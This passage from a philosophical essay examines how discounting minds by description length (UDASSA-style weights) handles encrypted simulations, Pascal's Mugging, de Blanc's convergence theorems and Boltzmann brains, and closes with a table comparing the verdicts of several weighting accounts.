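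Discounting minds by the time it takes to read them also affects people whose minds aren't encrypted. If one person's brain takes twice as long to read as another's because it has twice as many neurons, that person counts for half as much. But people never experience an outsider's reading of their brains, so on the equal-concern argument its running time shouldn't matter. Kt is a reasonable guide to which minds we are likely to discover, but that gives no reason to care less about the others.

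### A verdict that depends on the observer

Aaronson, in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, describes a scenario by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice wants to read some encrypted emails. She has the public key, which lets anyone encrypt data, but not the secret key needed to decrypt it. So she uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has the encrypted Alice read the emails. Inside the encryption, she seems to see them in plain text, but she can't feasibly bring out what she has learned.

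In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy argues that Alice would experience nothing inside the encrypted computation. In Kosoy's test, an agent uses its own beliefs to judge whether the physical world depends on a program's output. If Alice doesn't know the secret key, she expects the computer's states to look equally random whatever her encrypted self does, so the distance d between her predictions for two possible outputs is close to 0. If she knew the key, d could be close to 1.

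Kosoy offers this as an informal sketch, and it goes further than the original theory, whose bound is almost uninformative when d is close to 0. Even if the sketch can be made rigorous, it has the unwelcome implication that a torturer who has the key should believe there is a victim, while a bystander without it should not. If the torturer destroys and forgets the key, nobody has to count the victim any more. This makes it a poor way to decide whether someone else is in pain, though it may be an acceptable way for Alice to decide what she should expect to experience.

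### When more than one key fits

The search for a key fails if the decoder can't tell the right key from the wrong ones. This always happens with a one-time pad, which uses a random key as long as the message. Suppose each letter of the key sets how far to shift the corresponding letter of the message through the alphabet. The scrambled text QXJTM decrypts to HAPPY with the key JXUEO and to AGONY with the key QRVGO. Every other string of five letters also has a key that produces it, so a decoder without the key can learn only the message's length from the text.

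If someone encrypts a recording of a brain with a one-time pad and destroys the pad, what remains is no more useful for describing the mind than a rock, so its weight falls to the background level even under K. An agent who gives some weight to recordings would therefore have to say that destroying the pad makes a difference. But a computer can't multiply bits hidden by a one-time pad, so nobody could run a mind encrypted this way without the key. The pad can hide a recording of torture, but destroying the pad doesn't change the pain the victim felt when the recording was made.

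*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, by Anna Wegloop and Peter Vach, combines this ambiguity with homomorphic encryption. Their scheme leaves out Gentry's small random numbers, so it isn't secure, but it lets one number hide two bits. The bits are the remainders after dividing by two different keys, here 3 and 5:

| Number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
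| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160. With key 3 this is 1 × 1 = 1, and with key 5 it is 0 × 1 = 0, so one multiplication has correctly processed both pairs of bits. Larger keys allow the same trick with whole files. Wegloop and Vach use it to argue as follows:

1. Suppose that a simulation which behaves exactly like a person has the same experiences as that person.
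2. Encrypt a video of someone asking the person's name, and a video of a cat playing with yarn, as a single file that two different keys decrypt.
3. Run the simulation on this file. With one key, the output is the person's response to the question, so the run must have produced the experience of hearing it.
4. With the other key, the output is the response to the cat, so the same run must have produced the experience of watching the cat.
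5. These experiences are different, and one run can't have produced both. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

They also consider whether the experience depends on how the file was made. But a random number generator could have produced the same file, and then nothing would determine which experience belongs to it.

The weakest step is the assumption in step 5 that one run produces only one experience. Wegloop and Vach recognise that a run might produce every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. They reject this because a shaken box of sand can be interpreted as simulating people, so a computer would have an enormous number of experiences and nobody could simulate a particular one.

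But someone can accept two minds in the encrypted run without accepting any in the sand. If we replace 10 with 15 in the machine, the bit for key 3 changes from 1 to 0 and the bit for key 5 stays the same. Each set of bits can change separately and determines its own later values, so the machine carries out two computations at once. Chalmers already accepts that one computer can have two minds if it runs two suitable programs. The sand has no such structure, and its interpreter has to pick convenient grains after seeing where they went.

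Wegloop and Vach think that simulations of a happy person and a suffering one might be morally equivalent, but they don't infer that running either is harmless. They suggest that it may sometimes be best to treat simulated people as if they had the feelings they appear to have. If the run does contain two people, one happy and one in agony, destroying one or both keys doesn't change any of the numbers in the machine, and both computations continue.

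## What do the accounts say when numbers and stakes are extreme?

If searching for a lost key adds 40 bits to the rule for finding each encrypted person, then under graded discounting about a trillion of them together count as much as one ordinary person. How much a discount matters therefore depends on how many minds it applies to and how much is at stake for them. Except in cases involving a wall or a rock, the strange minds below are assumed to meet Chalmers's conditions, so someone who excludes contrived readings would count them in full.

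### Outnumbering one ordinary person

Suppose an agent can relieve the pain of either one ordinary person or N strangely encoded people, and everyone's pain is the same. If the rule for finding each strange mind is K bits longer than the rule for the ordinary one, the strange minds have a combined weight of N × 2^−K. They balance the ordinary person when

K = log₂ N

| Number of strange minds | Extra bits at which they balance one ordinary mind |
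|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 8 billion (about everyone alive) | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 40 |
| 10⁸⁰ (about the number of atoms in the observable universe) | 266 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |

If every atom in the observable universe hosted a mind whose rule was 266 bits longer than ours, or about 33 letters of plain text, all those minds together would count as much as one of us. If a dictionary for reading a gas supplies one bit for each millisecond of a simulated brain's life, it reaches 266 bits after about a quarter of a second of that life.

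More intense pain raises the threshold, as larger numbers do. If the strange minds' pain is a thousand times worse, they can have ten more bits and still balance the ordinary person.

The choice of programming language matters a lot near the threshold. If a translator between two languages takes 200 bits, a gap of 300 bits in one could be a gap of 100 bits in the other. In the first language, 10⁸⁰ strange minds would count for less than one ordinary person, while in the second they would count for about 10⁵⁰ ordinary people.

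The equal-concern argument implies that the agent should help the strange group once it has two members. Opposite-reading cancellation doesn't apply, because everyone in the example is suffering and no happy minds offset them. The constant-background argument doesn't apply either, because the agent's choice determines who suffers.

An agent may also be unsure which account is right. Suppose it is 99% confident in graded discounting and 1% confident in equal concern, and weights the value each account gives an option by these probabilities. The 1% alone makes 10⁸⁰ strange minds worth 10⁷⁸ ordinary people. The agent can therefore rely on the 266-bit threshold only if it is almost certain of the discount or combines its moral views in some other way.

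### A world with only strange observers

Suppose a trillion people live happily in a distant world, all encoded in unusual ways, and the shortest rule for finding any of them is 300 bits longer than the rule for finding one of us. If an agent uses the weights 2^−K without adjustment, the whole population counts for 10¹² × 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹, of an ordinary person, so the agent would let them all die to keep one of us from stubbing a toe.

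If the agent is only choosing between policies within that world, the discount makes no difference, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same 2⁻³⁰⁰. The discount causes problems when the agent compares worlds or doesn't know which one it is in. Suppose the agent's evidence makes the strange world a million times more likely than an ordinary one. A factor of a million is only about 20 bits, so a 300-bit discount still makes the agent act almost entirely for the benefit of people in the ordinary world.

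Relative weights avoid this result because they depend only on how an observer compares with others in the same world. In one version, the weights in each world add up to 1, which amounts to valuing average welfare. A trillion equally happy people get a trillionth each, so their world is as good as a world with one equally happy person. Another version gives a weight of 1 to the observer who is easiest to find in each world, so all trillion people count in full.

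Both versions have a problem with visitors. Suppose an ordinary traveller with a headache arrives in the strange world. She is now the easiest observer to find, so she gets nearly all the weight. Her headache makes a world of a trillion happy people slightly bad overall, even though nothing has happened to anyone else.

The equal-concern argument gives the distant population full weight before and after she arrives. It also fits the fact that each side can seem strange to the other, as with mirror-image people, since scientists in that world might need 300 extra bits to find us.

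### An offer to re-encode people instead of helping them

Suppose a computer is simulating a billion people in agony. An engineer offers either to cure all but one of them or to encrypt the whole simulation without changing anyone's pain.

If encryption adds 40 bits to the rule for finding each person, a billion encrypted people together count as 10⁹ × 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 0.0009, of a person. The cure leaves one person in agony, and that person has a weight of 1. An agent that only minimises weighted suffering would therefore encrypt all billion people rather than cure 999,999,999 of them.

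Encrypting the simulation again would add little, since the decoder could reuse its search instructions. But UDASSA also counts the bits needed to specify an observer's location. If the rule for finding observers uses coordinates, moving the population to a region 100 times larger in each dimension adds about 20 bits to each observer's location. The move then reduces the weighted suffering about as much as curing all but one person in every million.

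This result is hard to accept on any interpretation of the weights. If a lower weight means a fainter experience, the encrypted people would be as mistaken about their pain as Joe at the basketball game. If it means less care, encrypting them changes only how much the agent cares about them. If it means a smaller share of existence, encryption reduces the amount of agony, but none of the victims could detect this, just as nobody could notice a move from the two-atom computer to a thinner one.

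The agent could refuse such offers by fixing each person's weight before choosing. That protects people who already exist, but a company could get around it by encrypting its suffering workers from the start of their lives. Two workers with the same encoding would also have different weights if only one had started out unencrypted.

Relative weights solve the problem only when the engineer re-encodes everyone in the world, because all the weights then fall by the same factor and the rescaling restores them. If some ordinary people remain, the encrypted people's suffering still counts for almost nothing in the total.

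A similar problem arises for happy people. Shortening the rule for finding them by one bit doubles their weighted welfare, so an agent who weights welfare this way would rather save one bit by tidying up the computer that runs them than make them 90% happier. According to the equal-concern argument, tidying and encryption are both worthless unless they change what somebody experiences.

### Why bounded values are safe

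If the weights 2^−K add up to at most 1 and every value lies between −M and M, the discounted total also lies between −M and M.

This guarantee fails if the values have no limit. Suppose that for each number n there is a possibility with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and a value of 2ⁿ. Each possibility contributes 1, so the total is infinite. If the values grow like 4ⁿ, possibilities with lower weights contribute more, and they dominate the decision.

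The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this problem a memorable form in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger claims to have powers from outside our world and threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars. A short description can specify a truly enormous number with Knuth's up-arrow notation:

- 3↑3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of powers of 3 that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high

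The stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Suppose a theory on which the threat is genuine takes 1,000 bits to state and so gets a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10⁻³⁰¹ still leaves an enormous number. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky observes that this penalty for complexity seems strict in everyday life, where 20 more bits make a hypothesis a million times less probable, but the size of a hypothetical universe can grow far faster than the length of its description.

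People often reply that paying the stranger might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities cancel. Like opposite-reading cancellation, this reply fails unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, because even a tiny difference is enormous when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. The threat itself is also some evidence, however weak, about what the stranger will do.

### De Blanc's convergence result

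De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that this problem is general. In his model, an agent faces an unknown environment that takes a number as input and returns another. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, and some computable rule sets a minimum for these probabilities. A utility function assigns a value to each output.

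If the utility function is computable and unbounded, the agent's expected utility doesn't converge for any input it hasn't yet tried. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input. Like the Busy Beaver numbers (the most that a program of a given size can output before it stops), B(n) overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
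2. For each program, build a hypothesis that repeats all the known results and then returns an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's output.
3. These hypotheses have probabilities above a computable minimum, so 1 divided by their probability grows no faster than some computable function.
4. B(n) overtakes that function infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability and a utility whose product is at least 1 in size.
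5. A series with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

Expected utility always converges when the utility function is bounded, so for this agent, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded. Replacing 2^−K with 2^−2K wouldn't help, because the proof covers any prior with a positive computable lower bound.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and receives perceptions forever. If the agent's utility function has no computable upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. He suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, but he also considers using fewer hypotheses or an uncomputable utility function. For example, an agent that valued a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable,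 would have unbounded utilities but finite expected utilities.

The 2009 theorem also assumes that the agent values only its perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about how your family seems to you instead of about your family. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares about other minds. But the same difficulty arises in Tomasik's sum over readings, because a short program can describe a mind that suffers for 3↑↑↑↑3 years. If the disvalue of this suffering grows in proportion to how long it lasts, the weight 2^−K can't keep the total for a rock finite.

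One way to prevent this is to limit which minds a rock can hold. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik reports Almond's suggestion that someone could interpret a single electron as an entire algorithm. Tomasik doubts this, because an implementation usually needs a separate physical state for each computational state. Then a rock that passes through a million distinguishable states can host a run of at most a million steps, and if each step has limited value, the rock's total is finite. But the agent must still consider that the universe may be vastly larger than it looks.

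### Discounting the mugger's victims

Wei Dai responded to the mugging by discounting the victims as well as the threat. He began with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which he thought you should weight your future selves by their measures. He extended this to other people, using a measure based, like UDASSA's, on the number of bits needed to specify a person's universe and location.

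Suppose a universe takes w bits to describe and contains N equally easy-to-find people. Picking out one of them takes about log₂ N bits, so each person has a weight of

2^−(w + log₂ N) = 2^−w / N

All N victims together have a weight of 2^−w, however large N is, so the stranger gains nothing by adding another arrow to N.

One of Dai's correspondents objected with the example of a simple universe containing two very similar observers. The probability that you are each observer is 1/2, but each should have a moral weight of 1. If we use the same measure for probability and moral weight, two people seem to matter no more than one. The correspondent asked whether Dai was assuming that worlds with more observers are more probable, or was describing average rather than total utilitarianism.

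How much an extra person adds to the total weight depends on the finding rule. If the rule numbers the people, adding a second person makes each number one bit longer, so the two together count for as much as one person did before. If it uses coordinates, the second person can occupy an empty place without lengthening the first person's address, so the total doubles. The combined weight still can't exceed 2^−w. A universe large enough for 3↑↑↑↑3 people needs such long addresses that their combined weight depends roughly on the share of places they occupy. The coordinate rule therefore keeps ordinary addition within a universe of fixed size and still blocks the mugger's argument, but the same population counts for less in a larger universe.

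Dai's discount doesn't limit how intense suffering can be. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* quotes Nick Tarleton's suggestion that the stranger should threaten to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, however many people that involves. If a single moment could be that bad, one victim with a short address would be enough. Setting a maximum value for each observer-moment solves this problem. Longer suffering doesn't bring it back, because every later moment needs its own address.

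In the same forum post, komponisto proposed that the magnitude of a scenario's utility should never exceed the scenario's complexity. An outcome with 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility would need a description at least that long, and so would have a negligible probability. Dai objected that a short program could search through all scenarios until it found one that your brain valued at −3↑↑↑↑3. komponisto replied that the search would fail if the utilities were uncomputable, as they would be if they depended on Kolmogorov complexity. This answer resembles de Blanc's exception for uncomputable utilities, and it leaves the agent unable to calculate what it values.

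*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers an agent that values all computable universes, and more directly assumes that the agent's utility function is bounded. Discounting minds by 2^−K still requires a bound somewhere. At most, it lets the agent bound the value of each moment of experience and then add up any number of moments.

### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains are conscious brains that form by chance, with false memories, and usually dissolve almost at once. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, explain why cosmologists take them seriously. If empty space is perfectly stable, the standard cosmological model predicts that the universe will expand forever and approach a nearly empty state with a temperature about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero.

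The probability of a random fluctuation with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy. For a 1.4-kilogram brain, this is about 2^(−6 × 10⁶⁹). But the nearly empty state of the universe lasts forever, so brains formed by such fluctuations, called Boltzmann brains, would eventually outnumber brains like ours by an infinite factor.

Tomasik conjectures that a contrived reading of a wall as his brain should get about as much weight as the probability, per unit of time, that random particles form a Boltzmann brain. He imagines the reading as a set of "little ghostly arrows" that move at random until they happen to point from the wall's molecules to the parts of a brain. He offers this only as an intuition.

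The comparison shows why both numbers are so small, but they needn't be close. If a program of 10²¹ bits can describe a mind, that mind has a weight of at least about 2 to the power of −10²¹ in any object. The exponent for a brain that forms by fluctuation in nearly empty space is around 10⁴⁸ times larger in magnitude, because the fluctuation has to supply the brain's energy. Even in a gas that already contains the right atoms, about 10²⁶ of them would have to fall into place by chance, whereas a reading has to specify only the computation.

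A Boltzmann brain also has an ordinary encoding, since the rule that reads our brains would read it too while it lasts. A discount based only on encoding therefore gives it full weight. UDASSA can discount it for its remote location. If the finding rule uses coordinates, the total weight of all Boltzmann brains depends on the fraction of space and time they occupy, which is almost zero. A finding rule that listed brains in order of appearance could locate the earliest ones with far fewer bits, so the result again depends on which finding rule is shortest.

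### Should we expect to be one?

Azhar and colleagues reject unequal weights of this kind. Under their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, you should make predictions as if you were chosen at random from all observers at particular instants who believe exactly what you believe about yourself and your surroundings. If most of those observers are Boltzmann brains, you are almost certainly one too.

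Azhar and colleagues see no logically sound way to rule out a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains. Most of these brains would see their surroundings dissolve, which seems to conflict with what we observe, but a Boltzmann brain couldn't trust its memory of a stable world. The researchers set the theory aside as useless, because if it is true, you almost certainly can't do science. Suppose you give equal probability to two theories, one with no Boltzmann brains and another on which only one in a trillion observers with your beliefs is ordinary. The probability that the second theory is true and you are ordinary is then about one in two trillion.

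Other writers give such theories a prior probability near zero. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, objects that this could seem to let us control the future. Suppose we installed a machine that would create many deluded simulated people if and only if a nuclear war began. If we had ruled out worlds full of deluded minds in advance, we would have to conclude either that something would always sabotage the machine or that installing it would prevent nuclear war.

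Elga also rejects the argument that evidence for Boltzmann brains can't undermine ordinary science because it comes from ordinary science. He imagines that you swallow a pill and then seem to read on the bottle that the pill makes people hallucinate random labels. You can reasonably become more confident that you took such a pill, because otherwise the label would be false and you would be much less likely to see it. If you also suspect a misprint or some other mistake, you should conclude only that something "fishy" is going on. He thinks you may be right to draw the same conclusion from the cosmological evidence, without becoming very confident that you are a Boltzmann brain.

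Tomasik suggests acting as if you aren't a Boltzmann brain, since such a brain's choices have almost no predictable effect. That doesn't settle how much to care about Boltzmann brains. On the equal-concern argument, their combined welfare vastly outweighs ours. The constant-background argument is strongest here, because nobody can help a brain that will form by chance in the remote future. But the argument would fail for an agent that could make empty space decay, since that could prevent the brains from forming.

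### Suffering in simple physics

Graded discounting already favours simple computations, and the huge number of particles makes this more worrying. Tomasik says there are too few cartoon characters for their welfare to matter much, even if each deserves a tiny amount of concern. But there are so many physical processes that the same tiny concern for each could add up to an enormous total.

Suppose each of 10⁸⁰ atoms hosts one simple process. If each process has the same weight as a person, its welfare must be less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's for all the processes together to matter less than ten billion people. If the processes' rules are 80 bits shorter than a person's, each process has about 10²⁴ times a person's weight, and the limit falls to about 10⁻⁹⁴.

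A bound on total value can make an agent who is unsure whether particles suffer act mainly on the possibility that they don't. Suppose the value of S units of suffering is −S / (S + 10¹²), which never falls below −1. If only ten billion people suffer, one unit each, relieving one of them improves the total by about 10⁻¹². If particles add 10³⁰ units, even halving all the suffering in the universe improves it by only about 10⁻¹⁸. The bound keeps particles from dominating the agent's choices, but only by making the agent nearly indifferent to suffering once there is enough of it.

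The equal-concern argument can't determine whether an atom contains an observer. Opposite-reading cancellation doesn't help either, because the opposite of a bad reading of a particle may also be bad. The constant-background argument justifies ignoring these processes only if the agent can't change them.

### The verdicts compared

In the table, "absolute weights" are the weights 2^−K as they stand, and "relative weights" are the same weights rescaled within each world.

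| Case | Absolute weights | Relative weights | Equal concern | Opposite-reading cancellation | Constant background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸⁰ strange minds or one ordinary mind | Help the strange minds if the gap is under 266 bits | Same, if they share a world | Help the strange minds | No answer | No answer |
| A happy world with only strange observers | Almost worthless | Valuable until an ordinary observer arrives | Fully valuable | No answer | No answer |
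| Re-encoding instead of relief | Re-encode | No benefit if everyone is re-encoded; otherwise re-encode | Relieve the suffering | No answer | No answer |
| Stakes without limit | No answer unless values have a bound | No answer unless values have a bound | No answer unless total value has a bound | No answer | No answer |
| Boltzmann brains | Negligible if remote locations cost enough bits; otherwise they dominate | Same | They dominate | No answer | Ignore them if nobody can affect them |
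| Simple physical processes | May dominate | May dominate | No answer until we know whether they are observers | No answer | Ignore them if nobody can affect them |
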